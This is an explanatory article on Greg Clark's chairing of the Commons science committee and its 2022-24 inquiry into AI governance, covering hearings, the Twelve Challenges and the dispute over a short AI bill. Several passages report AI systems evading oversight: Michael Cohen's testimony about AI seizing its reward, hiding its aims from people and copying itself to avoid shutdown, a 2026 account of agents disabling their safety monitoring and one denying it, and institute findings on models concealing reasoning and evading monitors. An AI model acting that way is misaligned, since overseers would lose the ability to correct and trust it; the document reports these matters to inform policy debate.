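# Greg Clark's chairmanship of the Commons science committee and its work on AI, 2020 to 2024

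## Greg Clark, the committee and its AI inquiry

Greg Clark is a British Conservative politician who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology from January 2020 to May 2024, except for three months in 2022. In October 2022 the committee opened an inquiry into how the United Kingdom should govern artificial intelligence. It published an interim report in August 2023 and a final report in May 2024. The Science and Technology Committee was renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 to match a new government department.

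### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs. Each departmental committee examines its department's spending, policies and administration, according to UK Parliament's guide *Select Committees*. The science committee also has the wider task of checking that policy across government rests on sound scientific evidence. This gave it grounds to examine AI in 2022, even though a different department, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, was writing the government's AI policy.

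Select committees do most of their work through inquiries. A committee publishes terms of reference, invites written evidence, questions some witnesses in public, and then agrees a report with recommendations. Its main formal power is to send for "persons, papers and records". According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, this power does not extend to ministers, other MPs or members of the Lords, and most observers accept that committees cannot enforce it against anyone else. They rely on goodwill and on the embarrassment of refusing. Ministers still routinely attend, and a bad performance can damage a minister's career. Amber Rudd resigned as Home Secretary in April 2018 after inadvertently misleading the Home Affairs Committee over the Windrush scandal.

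A committee cannot make law, and its recommendations take effect only if the government, or whichever body the committee addressed, chooses to adopt them. Governments have undertaken to reply to each report within about 60 days, though the Institute for Government notes that they often take longer. The reply to the interim report on AI appeared after 77 days. Ministers may reject every recommendation, but they have to give their reasons in public. Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament is dissolved for a general election, and any draft report that members have not yet agreed goes unpublished.

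The parties share out the chairs roughly in proportion to their seats. MPs from the party allotted a chair may then stand for it, and the whole House votes by secret ballot. The Commons introduced these elections in 2010, which gave chairs a standing that does not depend on the favour of party managers. Many candidates face no opponent. The Institute for Government's *Election of select committee chairs and members in the House of Commons* counts 13 chairs who took their posts unopposed in 2020. The think tank's research found that the chair determines a committee's impact more than any other factor, but the other members can outvote the chair.

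### Clark's route to the chair

Clark became MP for Tunbridge Wells in 2005. His ministerial posts included minister for universities and science, from July 2014 to May 2015, and Business Secretary, from July 2016 to July 2019. In November 2017 his department published an industrial strategy that named AI and data as one of four "grand challenges" for the British economy. Clark had therefore promoted AI as a source of growth before he took up the question of how to regulate it.

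Boris Johnson dropped Clark from the cabinet on becoming Prime Minister in July 2019. That September Clark voted against the government to let the Commons debate a bill that would stop Britain leaving the European Union without a deal. The Conservatives withdrew the whip, which in effect expelled Clark from the parliamentary party, and restored it eight weeks later. On 29 January 2020 Clark was elected chair of the committee, beating fellow Conservative Stephen Metcalfe, according to Research Professional News' *Greg Clark among new House of Commons committee chairs* (2020). Metcalfe had chaired the committee in 2016 and 2017, and returned as an ordinary member in October 2022, in time for the AI inquiry.

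Clark gave up the committee chair in July 2022, although some biographies say he kept it throughout. On 7 July, as Johnson's government collapsed, he returned to the cabinet as Secretary of State for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2022), the official record of the Commons, shows that on 13 July the Speaker told MPs Clark had written to resign as chair, and declared the post vacant. Research Professional News (2022) reported that two committee members, Aaron Bell (Conservative) and Carol Monaghan (Scottish National Party), took over as interim chairs.

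The Speaker first set a September date for the election of a successor, but nominations closed on 11 October. By then Liz Truss had replaced Johnson and Clark was a backbencher again. The Speaker announced that Clark was the only candidate and would take the post without a ballot; the website Parallel Parliament reproduces the announcement as *Speaker's Statement* (2022). In a statement on his own website, Clark said he was able to "resume" the chairmanship and thanked Bell and Monaghan for steering the committee in the interim. The post had been vacant from 13 July to 11 October, and the AI inquiry opened nine days after Clark's return.

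Covid dominated the early part of Clark's first term. The committee opened an inquiry into British science and global disease outbreaks on 20 March 2020 and produced a first report on 8 January 2021. By October 2022 it was also running inquiries into nuclear power, the space industry and personal health data. AI had already come up once, in January 2022, when the committee took evidence on research that uses AI as part of an inquiry into whether scientists can reproduce one another's results (UK Parliament, 2022).

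### The inquiry

The committee announced its inquiry on 20 October 2022, a few hours before Truss resigned. The inquiry started from the government's July proposals for a "pro-innovation" framework of AI regulation. Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* (2022) reported that MPs would pay particular attention to bias in algorithms and to the secrecy around their use by companies and public bodies. MPs also wanted to know how people could challenge decisions made by machines. In his launch statement, Clark praised AI's "extraordinary potential", expressed doubt about whether existing regulation suited it, and called effective regulation "crucial".

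These concerns date from a time when AI policy was mostly about software that sorts, scores and predicts. Written evidence was due by 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The wording of the inquiry's three questions changed along the way. At the launch, as the solicitor Tom Whittaker, in *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry*, set out, the committee asked how well current governance worked, whether the government's proposed approach was the right one, and how it compared with other countries' plans. Ten months later, in the interim report, formally the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the questions were these:

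- how AI affects the economy and the various parts of social life;
- whether AI, in its various uses, needs regulation, and of what kind;
- what to make of the UK government's proposals for governing it.

The later version is broader. It opens with the effects of the technology. The comparison with other countries is no longer one of the headline questions but has its own chapter. The members said they were publishing an interim report because the recent pace of development had made the debate "less theoretical, more significant, and more complex".

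The main dates, most of them from UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, run as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2022 | The committee opens the inquiry |
| 25 November 2022 | Deadline for written evidence |
| January to May 2023 | First six hearings |
| 29 March 2023 | The government publishes its AI white paper |
| 31 August 2023 | Interim report |
| October to December 2023 | Last three hearings |
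| 16 November 2023 | The government's reply to the interim report |
| 28 May 2024 | Final report |

By the time of the interim report the committee had published over 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses, including academics, companies, campaigners and people affected by the technology. On 22 February 2023 members questioned managers from Google, BT and Microsoft, and then two professors of computer science, Wendy Hall and Nigel Shadbolt. In May they heard evidence on police use of AI from witnesses including the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence. In the autumn they questioned the people who would have to carry out the government's plan. According to the UK Parliament page for the inquiry, the heads of the communications regulator Ofcom and of the data protection regulator appeared on 25 October, and the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, on 13 December.

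Eleven MPs sat on the committee when it agreed the interim report: six Conservatives including Clark, four Labour members and Monaghan for the Scottish National Party. Because the opposition members were a minority, the committee could criticise the government's AI policy in a report only if at least some Conservative members consented.

### The AI white paper

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the white paper the committee had been waiting for, which had been due by the end of 2022. A white paper sets out government policy before legislation or in place of it. Ministers proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate AI law. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI, "rather than the technology itself", and to leave the task to each field's existing regulators. A bank that used AI to decide on loans would answer to the Financial Conduct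 Authority for its treatment of customers and to the Information Commissioner's Office for its handling of their data.

To keep these regulators consistent with one another, the government gave them five principles:

1. Safety, security and robustness.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability.
3. Fairness.
4. Accountability and governance.
5. Contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

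At first the principles would have no legal force. Each regulator would interpret them for its own sector, with help from a central government team that would monitor risks across the economy, watch for new developments and judge whether the arrangement was working. Within six months, ministers planned to issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance and assess how well the main regulators could apply them. Regulators would publish their own guidance within a year. A first version of the central functions and a draft register of AI risks would take a year or longer.

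The government expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to give regulators a statutory duty to have due regard to the five principles. A regulator would have to take the principles into account in its decisions, and could face a legal challenge if it ignored them. The duty would not dictate what the regulator decided, and it would place no direct obligation on companies that build or use AI.

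The plan depended heavily on the regulators' capacity. The government admitted in the white paper that while some regulators had the resources they needed, others had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise", which created a risk of inconsistent enforcement. This is why the committee later took an interest in a gap analysis, a review of whether each regulator has the powers, money and skills to deal with AI in its field. The phrase also appears in the white paper, but there it refers to a general exercise in spotting new trends in the technology.

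Witnesses mostly liked the approach. Representatives of Google and Microsoft welcomed regulation based on principles. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, saw many advantages in fitting the rules to the context but thought implementation would be the hard part. In a press release reproduced on the website WiredGov, the committee broadly agreed with building on existing regulators. It disagreed with ministers over the due-regard duty and whether the government could safely wait before asking Parliament to enact it.

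### Whose views a committee report records

The committee's reports are imperfect evidence of Clark's own opinions, although his name heads them and newspapers often treat a report as the chair's view. Chairs usually seek every member's endorsement because it makes a report more likely to win support across the parties, so the text had to be acceptable to all or most of eleven MPs from three parties. Where Clark held a stronger view than his colleagues, the report may well be milder, and some passages may be there because another member wanted them.

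Much of the interim report also consists of other people's testimony. The passage on employment is almost entirely quotation. Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the effect on jobs could be as big as that of the industrial revolution. Hugh Milward of Microsoft expected AI to assist workers, not replace them. The committee did not take a side, and only asked policymakers to anticipate and manage the disruption. Members also had ChatGPT write the report's first paragraph, which they disclosed in the second.

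There is still reason to think Clark accepted the main conclusions. The chair normally puts a draft report before the committee, and a chair who disagreed with a central recommendation would be unlikely to propose it and then defend it in public.

Clark's own words are better evidence, but they also need care. A chair may put an argument to a witness to see how the witness answers it, without holding that view himself. Clark also did not lead every session. *Oral evidence* (2023), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript of the hearing with Google, BT and Microsoft, lists Clark as present but Aaron Bell as chair. Clark's comments to the press are the most direct source. The committee's release of 31 August 2023 separates them from the collective findings, giving the members' conclusions first and then Clark's remarks under the heading "Chair's comment".

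## How Clark and the committee described the risks of AI

### The first hearing

The committee held its first hearing on AI governance on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Clark opened it by saying he had asked ChatGPT for three questions for a select committee inquiry into regulating AI. Within two seconds he had questions on ethics and transparency, on jobs and the economy, and on how to balance innovation against protecting the public. They were so close to the committee's own that its clerks thought ChatGPT had probably found the inquiry's terms of reference. That is unlikely, because the chatbot could not then search the web and its training data stopped in 2021, a year before the inquiry began.

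The first two witnesses were Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at the University of Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science there. According to the committee's transcript, Clark asked Osborne to define AI, to distinguish it from machine learning, and to say what he literally meant by an AI "arms race". Osborne was content with the government's definition, which was based on adaptiveness and autonomy, but doubted that anyone would find a single definition for such a varied field. He advised judging each application on its merits, which Clark called "a very important steer".

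Later in the session, Cohen told the MPs he thought AI was the wrong concept to regulate. He proposed rules for a narrower class of systems, artificial agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. Osborne's advice leads to rules on particular uses, such as hiring or policing, which was the approach of the white paper published two months later. Cohen's advice leads to limits on how developers may build certain systems, whatever the use.

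Members also disagreed about whether AI would replace people or only assist them. Stephen Metcalfe said he had started a parliamentary group on AI in 2016 because people feared that machines would replace workers, but six or seven years later he had only seen them help people work. He asked Cohen for an example of AI replacing people. Cohen had none, but pointed to what happened to horses after the combustion engine. Clark then asked whether this helping role was "just a current and temporary restriction", and whether AI would move from assisting people to supplanting them if a machine could analyse a medical condition better than the most eminent physician.

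Osborne agreed that no law kept AI limited, and said systems at least as capable as people might arrive this century, though not soon. He warned Clark against reading too much into AI's wins at games, where the rules are explicit and data is plentiful. The committee wrote in the summary of its interim report that AI should not be seen as capable of supplanting humans "in all areas of society and the economy".

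### Cohen's argument about superhuman AI

Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member, asked Cohen what risks AI posed to the people who use or encounter it. He replied that superhuman AI, meaning AI better than people at almost any task, posed a different class of risk and "could kill everyone".

Cohen began his argument with the example of a dog trained with treats. The dog behaves because that is the only way it can get a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can feed itself and ignore its owner. A bear in the woods would probably take the bag of treats by force. Developers train some AI systems in a broadly similar way, by giving positive feedback for the actions they want, and the system learns to choose whatever actions bring more of it. A weak system can get the feedback only by doing what its trainers intend, but a system powerful enough to take control of the feedback would do better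 by seizing it, then securing its hold with as much energy as it could gather. Cohen said that this would leave no energy for humans. His argument requires only that the system become much more powerful, not that it be malicious or acquire a new goal.

Cohen limited the claim to systems that plan. He did not expect the same outcome from systems that only predict or that imitate people. Regulators could therefore prohibit the dangerous designs while keeping most of AI's economic value. He saw a small chance that such a system would be built within five years, and a chance that it would take another 60.

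Metcalfe compared the story to the film *Terminator* and asked why people could not "just pull the plug". Cohen answered that they could today, but that a much cleverer system would avoid raising alarm while people could still unplug it, and might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and moved on without saying which step he rejected.

Aaron Bell pressed harder, likening the concern about AI to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen replied that the fears about CERN had faded when researchers examined them closely, but the concern about AI had not. He conceded that it was difficult to accept that AI systems could become as good at outwitting people in world politics as they already were in simple games. Much of the disagreement is about whether this could happen, and Osborne's warning about games gives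 some reason to doubt it.

Osborne nevertheless endorsed everything Cohen had said. He argued that intelligence had allowed humans to transform the earth, and that a technology that captured it could threaten humans as humans had threatened the dodo. He took some hope from the international control of nuclear weapons. Cohen thought countries could cooperate once they understood the danger, since nobody would race to press a button marked "geopolitical dominance" if they knew it would kill everyone.

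### The Twelve Challenges

By the summer of 2023 the committee had organised its evidence into twelve problems that it said any system of AI governance must address. In shortened form, the Twelve Challenges in the interim report are:

1. **Bias:** AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable.
2. **Privacy:** AI can identify people and use their personal information in ways the public does not want.
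3. **Misrepresentation:** people can use AI to fake someone's words, opinions or conduct.
4. **Access to data:** few organisations hold the very large datasets that the most powerful AI needs.
5. **Access to compute:** few organisations have enough computing power.
6. **Black box:** some models cannot explain their results.
7. **Open source:** open code may help transparency and innovation, while private code may make harms easier to regulate but concentrate the market.
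8. **Intellectual property and copyright:** some models make use of other people's work.
9. **Liability:** the law must settle whether developers or providers answer for harm that others do with AI.
10. **Employment:** AI will disrupt jobs.
11. **International coordination:** AI is a global technology, so countries must develop the rules together.
12. **Existential:** some people think AI is a major threat to human life.

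The committee gave no reason for the order of its list of risks, and Clark denied that any item had priority, telling The Independent that they "all have to be addressed together". Still, the list runs roughly from harms supported by evidence to harms that experts dispute. On bias, for instance, the committee had heard from Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which tested the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software. The software showed signs of bias against black people at low matching thresholds. Mansfield believed that the police had been using higher thresholds, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch disputed this, saying the force had often used lower ones.

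The committee listed existential risk last and described it cautiously, attributing the fear to "some people". It said that, if such a threat was possible, governance needed to provide protections for national security. That remedy suits the threats raised by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange, who had warned of new biological or chemical weapons and of damage to nuclear deterrence. Security services already work on such threats. The remedy is less suited to Cohen's scenario, in which the danger comes from the system itself and a friendly company in an allied country could build it by mistake.

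In its passage on existential risk, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted Cohen's button analogy, which explained why he thought countries might cooperate. It left out his treat cupboard analogy, which explained why he thought AI might kill people. The passage also cited two sceptics from outside the inquiry. Joelle Pineau of Meta complained that talk of human-level AI crowded out discussion of anything else, and Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* suggested that an idea that resembled bad science fiction might be bad science fiction.

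The committee took a firmer position in its final report. It endorsed the government's view that existential risks were "high impact but low probability", and wanted regulators to concentrate on present effects. It gave the main responsibility for existential risk to the national security services, supported by the AI Safety Institute, which ministers had set up in 2023 to test frontier models. But the committee offered little evidence that the probability was low. In a paper it cited, written for the AI summit in Seoul that month, international experts found no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur.

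### Tools that follow instructions

In its interim report, the committee also wrote that AI is like other technologies, in that humans instruct a tool and use its output to help with their work. It said people should not view AI as "a form of magic" or as something that creates sentient machines capable of improving themselves and making decisions independently.

This was a fair description of how most people used ChatGPT in 2023. It fitted less well with Osborne's evidence at the committee's first hearing that AI could "take actions on our behalf". It describes the AI agents of 2026 badly, because an agent receives a goal and chooses many of the steps towards it, often without a person checking each one. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covered two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.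 One of them then falsely denied it. Humans had instructed both agents, but nobody had asked them to weaken the monitoring. The committee's sentence also covered whether machines are sentient, which is a separate question.

By May 2024 the members had begun to adjust their position. In their final report they noted that the AI Safety Institute planned to test for systems able to copy themselves, deceive people and create more powerful models. They also quoted a finding from the Seoul paper that AI agents might tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, because doing so would help them reach their goals. Cohen had told them something similar 16 months earlier.

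### Clark's own emphasis

In August 2023 Clark sounded more alarmed about extreme risks than the committee did in the report he was launching. He told PoliticsHome (*Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI Ahead Of Rest Of World*) that one of the government's own advisers had said AI could threaten many lives within two years. Clark argued that after such a warning ministers could not say "we'll worry about it in the long term", and that the security services should already be working on it.

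The adviser was evidently Matt Clifford, whose remark the committee had quoted in the interim report. Clifford had spoken of threats that could kill "many humans, not all humans", given where he expected models to be in two years. Clark's paraphrase stayed close to the original words, but Clifford later said that headlines based on the interview did not reflect his views, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

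Healthcare was Clark's preferred example of both AI's benefits and its dangers. The charity Patient Safety Learning quotes him as saying that AI's "most exciting" opportunities were in healthcare, and reports that he thought the field also illustrated AI's major risks. He told The Independent that one of these risks was that a system trained on data from one sample or ethnic group may give inaccurate recommendations.

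By autumn 2023 Clark's emphasis had moved towards near-term harms. On 1 and 2 November the government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Clark welcomed it, but said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023) that existential risk was only one of the twelve challenges. He said many of the "here and now challenges" needed an urgent response, and named bias, faked speech, the exposure of personal data and the choice between open and private models. The release's headline went slightly further, calling for the "same urgency and unity" on near-term problems as on frontier risks.

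Clark also worried about how governments would respond to frontier risks. Companies at the summit had agreed to let governments test their models. In PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*, he observed that ministers would have to act if they found something dangerous, but that nobody had settled how.

### Whether bias is a safety risk

On 8 November Clark questioned Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit, and Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology. He began by asking how they defined safety. Clifford's definition covered, first, what powerful systems can do and who has access to those abilities and, second, how far a system's actions match its user's intentions. Clark asked whether unacceptable bias counted. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford said, though he later listed this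 among the points on which international opinion remained divided. Both witnesses rejected a sharp division between short-term and long-term risks, because the models were improving so quickly.

The definition had consequences for policy because ministers had committed £100 million to the new institute's work on safety up to 2025, and promised to keep funding it at that level until 2030, but had left harms from everyday uses of AI to existing regulators. According to the transcript from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Mian used the term "non-safety issues" for issues that arise from deploying AI. A few minutes later Clark asked him whether bias in software that screens tenants was not a matter of safety. Mian replied that safety included problems "that are presenting now". After comparing Britain's efforts with those of the United States, Clark asked where the government's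 directions to regulators were. Mian, who had accepted the broad meaning of safety, was not certain that regulators needed any.

In the Commons chamber the next day, Clark congratulated ministers on the summit but said it was vital to deal with "the here-and-now risks of the AI being deployed already", as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records. He argued that some risks were already well understood, and asked Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, to reconsider legislating before the election. She agreed that the government would eventually have to legislate, but wanted to understand the risks properly first.

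### The black box

A black box is a model that gets from input to output in a way nobody can inspect or explain. At the first hearing, Crouch asked how anyone could regulate one. Cohen thought that regulators should control the design of the algorithms that produce such models, and that trying to look inside the models was less likely to succeed.

Other witnesses disagreed about how much explanation to demand. Nigel Shadbolt, the Oxford computer scientist, called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future models must be black boxes, and wanted society to insist on greater transparency. Researchers in Birmingham replied that parts of medicine were already hard to explain. They thought explanations desirable but not essential where a treatment had proved safe and effective. The law firm Burges Salmon submitted that the better a model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. The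 committee set out these positions in its interim report without choosing between them.

In its final report, which UK Parliament published on 28 May 2024, the committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching of the twelve challenges, because the reasoning behind a model's recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". It said regulators should prioritise testing and verifying what models produce, while still trying to establish how they produced it. The committee wanted independent tests before an AI tool was used, and regular publication of the bias in its results, much as companies report their pay gaps.

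In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark said that biases might not be detectable in the way a model was built, so assessors would have to test its outputs for "unacceptable consequences". This is a sound way to test for bias, because a tester can submit thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity and compare the decisions without knowing how the model works. Clifford had told the committee about a similar test, in which researchers at the new institute gave a model cues that a user was working class and it offered less ambitious advice.

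At the first hearing, Manish Patel, whose company Jiva.ai develops AI for healthcare, had also warned against relying on results alone. He described an algorithm that appeared to detect breast cancer very well from scans. When its developers examined how it reached its answers, they found that it was using a corner of the image where the diagnosis was already printed, a flaw that more tests on the same kind of scan would not have revealed.

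The committee was also inconsistent about human oversight. It warned in the summary of its report that a person supervising a model "may be unequal to the power and complexity" of that model, but elsewhere in the report it wanted trained humans to review and verify every algorithmic decision in sensitive fields such as insurance and recruitment.

Cohen raised a more fundamental objection to testing in January 2023. Metcalfe had asked whether repeated testing could replace explanation, and Cohen said it might in some settings, but that running a system through "a bunch of tests" would not help much with catastrophic behaviour. Tests can reveal bias in a lending model because the model does not hide it. A system of the kind Cohen feared would behave well for as long as its overseers could stop it. Clark's public argument for testing was about bias and did not address this objection.

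Later evidence gives each of them some support. Tests can catch serious faults. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described how OpenAI held back a model that fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. But the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) found that oversight was getting harder. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so overseers can see partly into the black box, which the committee could not do in 2024. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a report by the institute, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked.

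The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a second system watched for attempts. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were told to escape, the experiment does not show that they would try it unprompted. It is evidence against relying on outputs alone, however, and the institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning.

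## The case for a short AI law, and the government's refusal

From August 2023 Clark pressed ministers for a short law requiring regulators to have due regard to the white paper's five principles. The government had proposed this duty itself but had never set a date for it. Over the next six months Clark raised it in a committee report, in the press, at two hearings and in the Commons chamber.

### What the committee asked for

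On 19 July 2023 Clark put the draft interim report before the committee. The committee's minutes show that the eight members present agreed all 124 paragraphs without a vote. They accepted the government's decision to rely on existing regulators as "a sensible starting point", because a new body would take time to set up. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority were already working together on AI through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The members thought the Twelve Challenges might still need stronger central coordination.

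The committee's two main requests were a gap analysis of the regulators' resources and legal powers, and a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech that November, when the government would list the laws it planned for the coming session of Parliament. The bill would contain at least the due-regard duty, and could include "any further requirements that may emerge".

The gap analysis was the obvious way to find out what the bill needed to contain besides the duty, but the King's Speech came less than ten weeks after the report. Ministers would have had to review the regulators very quickly, or introduce the duty alone and leave any missing powers for later.

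Rishi Sunak had also signalled that he was in no hurry to legislate. Two weeks before the members agreed their report, he told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, that the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation".

### Why existing regulators might need a law

Clark supported relying on existing regulators, but he told PoliticsHome that the government had to be sure "all of the regulators, not just some of them" had the powers, money and skills they needed. Regulators get their powers from Acts of Parliament. If AI causes a harm that those Acts do not cover, a regulator may be unable to respond, even if ministers want it to.

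The due-regard duty deals with a slightly different problem. A regulator with its own statutory objectives may hesitate to give much weight to a principle that appears only in a government policy paper. The duty would give it a legal reason to do so, but no new powers to investigate or fine companies. Clark tended not to distinguish the duty from new powers. In November he described the proposed bill as a way to ensure regulators' powers were "up to date", which the duty alone would not have done.

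### Clark's argument to the press

Clark argued for speed in an interview for PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI*. He said the session opening in November would probably be the last before a general election. If the government missed that chance and the election came in late 2024, no new AI law could reach the statute book before "mid to late 2025". Until then, AI would keep spreading with no statutory means of governing it. The European Union and the United States would also be writing their own rules, which could become the default "even if we had a better model in mind".

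The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release for the report, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, compared the danger to what had happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies with customers in Europe have to follow the GDPR there, and many find it simpler to follow it everywhere. Other countries then find it hard to persuade them to follow a different standard.

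The argument about the parliamentary calendar was sound, but the comparison with the GDPR was weaker. The GDPR spread because it binds companies and the European market is too large for them to ignore. A duty on British regulators would not have bound any company directly, so businesses abroad would have had little to adopt. Other governments might have copied the British approach, as Clark hoped, but a one-clause law would have done little to promote it.

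Clark was more restrained in the press release than in the interview, saying the government "may well need to move with greater urgency". The specialist press concentrated on the risk of delay. Computer Weekly quoted the committee's call for a bill and its warning about going three years without new law. Global Relay's headline, *UK falling behind on AI regulation*, overstated the report, which described falling behind only as a risk. A government spokesperson told PoliticsHome about the coming summit, the "proportionate and adaptable" white paper and £100 million for AI safety, but did not mention a bill.

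### The King's Speech

In a written statement on 19 September (Hansard, 2023), ministers announced that they had set up a central AI risk function, part of the central support promised in the white paper. They had received more than 400 responses to the white paper and promised to reply to them "later this year", after the summit. On 2 November, as the summit closed, Clark called for a prompt answer to the interim report and an urgent one to the white paper consultation, which had ended in June.

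The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), Clark called the omission "disappointing". He said that the EU and the US had both moved closer to setting the standard since August, and that by 2025 it might be "too late for the UK's approach to become the international standard".

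Two days later, according to Hansard, Clark told Michelle Donelan in the Commons that the session was the "final opportunity" before an election to stop other countries' laws overtaking Britain's. Donelan replied that the government could do a lot without legislation, and gave the summit's agreement on testing models as an example.

### American guidance and a British voluntary standard

On 8 November, the day after the King's Speech, the committee questioned Matt Clifford and Emran Mian about the summit. According to the committee's transcript, Clark raised a speech that Kamala Harris, then US Vice-President, had given in London a week earlier. Harris had said that a new American AI safety institute would issue technical guidance to regulators on matters such as watermarking and harmful discrimination by algorithms. Clark asked whether the British institute would do the same. Mian said it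 was probably too early for a definitive answer.

Clark suggested to Mian that Britain was behind. Mian answered that the government had not waited for an institute to act on the transparency of algorithms, because it already had a standard for recording how public bodies use them. Clark got him to confirm that the standard was voluntary, then said that it had produced only six reports in over a year and that the white paper did not mention it. Mian did not dispute the figures and agreed that more work was needed.

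Clark then described a draft memorandum from the US President's office that would give every federal agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. These officers would have to report on sensitive uses of AI, including facial matching, asylum decisions, predictions of reoffending and tenant screening. Shortly afterwards, Clark asked for the equivalent British directions, but Mian was not certain that regulators needed them.

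The figure of six reports was embarrassing for a government that claimed to be ahead. But Clark pushed the American comparison too far. Harris had promised guidance, which Clark was soon calling "directions". The draft memorandum dealt with federal agencies' own use of AI, and did not tell regulators how to supervise private companies. The White House was also acting by executive order, without a new law from Congress. British ministers did not need a bill either to tell their own departments to publish records of their algorithms. A statute would have made more difference to independent regulators, which ministers cannot simply instruct.

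### Who had checked the regulators' powers?

Tracey Crouch asked Mian why the government thought a bill was unnecessary. He replied that it had "not yet seen evidence that regulators lack the powers" to deal with AI. He said the Information Commissioner was already taking enforcement action over data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority was studying the market for large AI models. The government would reconsider, he said, if regulators reported that they could not deal with a significant harm.

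Mian told Clark that, in the department's assessment, the Information Commissioner needed no extra powers. Clark asked to see the assessment, but Mian worried about duplicating what the Commissioner had already published. When Clark asked again, Mian offered to cover the point in the reply to the white paper consultation or in a letter.

As his next example, Clark asked which regulator was responsible for stopping deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images) from disrupting elections. Mian named the Electoral Commission. When Clark asked whether it had the powers it needed, Mian began to explain that deepfakes were not yet widespread in politics. "With respect, that is not the question," said Clark. Mian said he did not have the answer, and that the government was considering it as part of its reply to the consultation.

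Clark argued that it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed changing for AI. Mian answered that Parliament had been updating those powers all along. The Online Safety Act had just given Ofcom new ones, and bills on digital markets and data protection were in progress. Clark said this proved his point. Those regulators had new powers, he argued, because a bill in their field happened to be available, and other regulators had no such bill. Mian conceded that the judgement about further legislation was "really finely balanced".

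Clifford offered a better defence, arguing that AI mostly changes the scale of a harm and not its kind. He assumed that the Electoral Commission could already intervene if someone doctored a photograph of Clark to put off voters, in which case it might need more staff and skills to deal with deepfakes but no new powers. But he admitted to knowing nothing about the Commission, and his example was a bad one because the Commission has no general power over whether campaign material is true. It polices campaign money and the labels showing who is behind an advertisement. Clark did not point this out, and replied only that the committee thought it worth checking the regulators' powers "rather than assuming".

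He repeated the question in the Commons a week later, after the intelligence agency GCHQ warned of deepfakes at the next election. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) records that he asked Saqib Bhatti, a newly appointed minister, whether he was "absolutely confident" that the Commission had all the powers it needed. Bhatti expressed confidence in the government's defending democracy taskforce and offered Clark a meeting, but did not say whether the Commission had the powers.

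### Donelan and the one-clause bill

Donelan gave the fullest version of the government's case to the Commons science committee on 13 December. She said AI was developing faster than any previous technology and no country fully understood its risks, so a rushed law could miss some of those risks and stifle innovation. An average bill took about a year to pass, and companies would release their next models within six months. The AI Safety Institute could test those models as soon as they were ready, and leading companies had agreed to testing before deployment. Officials in Brussels had told her that the EU's equivalent of the institute would not be fully functional for two to three years. Donelan accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

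Clark asked Donelan how it would stifle innovation "if there was a one-clause Bill" requiring regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles. Donelan replied that regulators had to obey the law anyway, and explained why the principles were useful. Clark asked what the problem would be with regulators having regard to the government's own principles. Donelan said this was only one aspect of what people might want in a law. Clark answered that the government itself had said this aspect would be needed.

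Donelan then said it would be "very peculiar" to pass a one-clause bill on only one aspect of AI. Clark called this "instructive" and inferred that she now had a broader law in mind. She said the government had not decided what a bill would contain. When she complained that people presumed legislation was the only answer, Clark told her the presumption came from the white paper. She correctly replied that the white paper had not promised a law within that Parliament.

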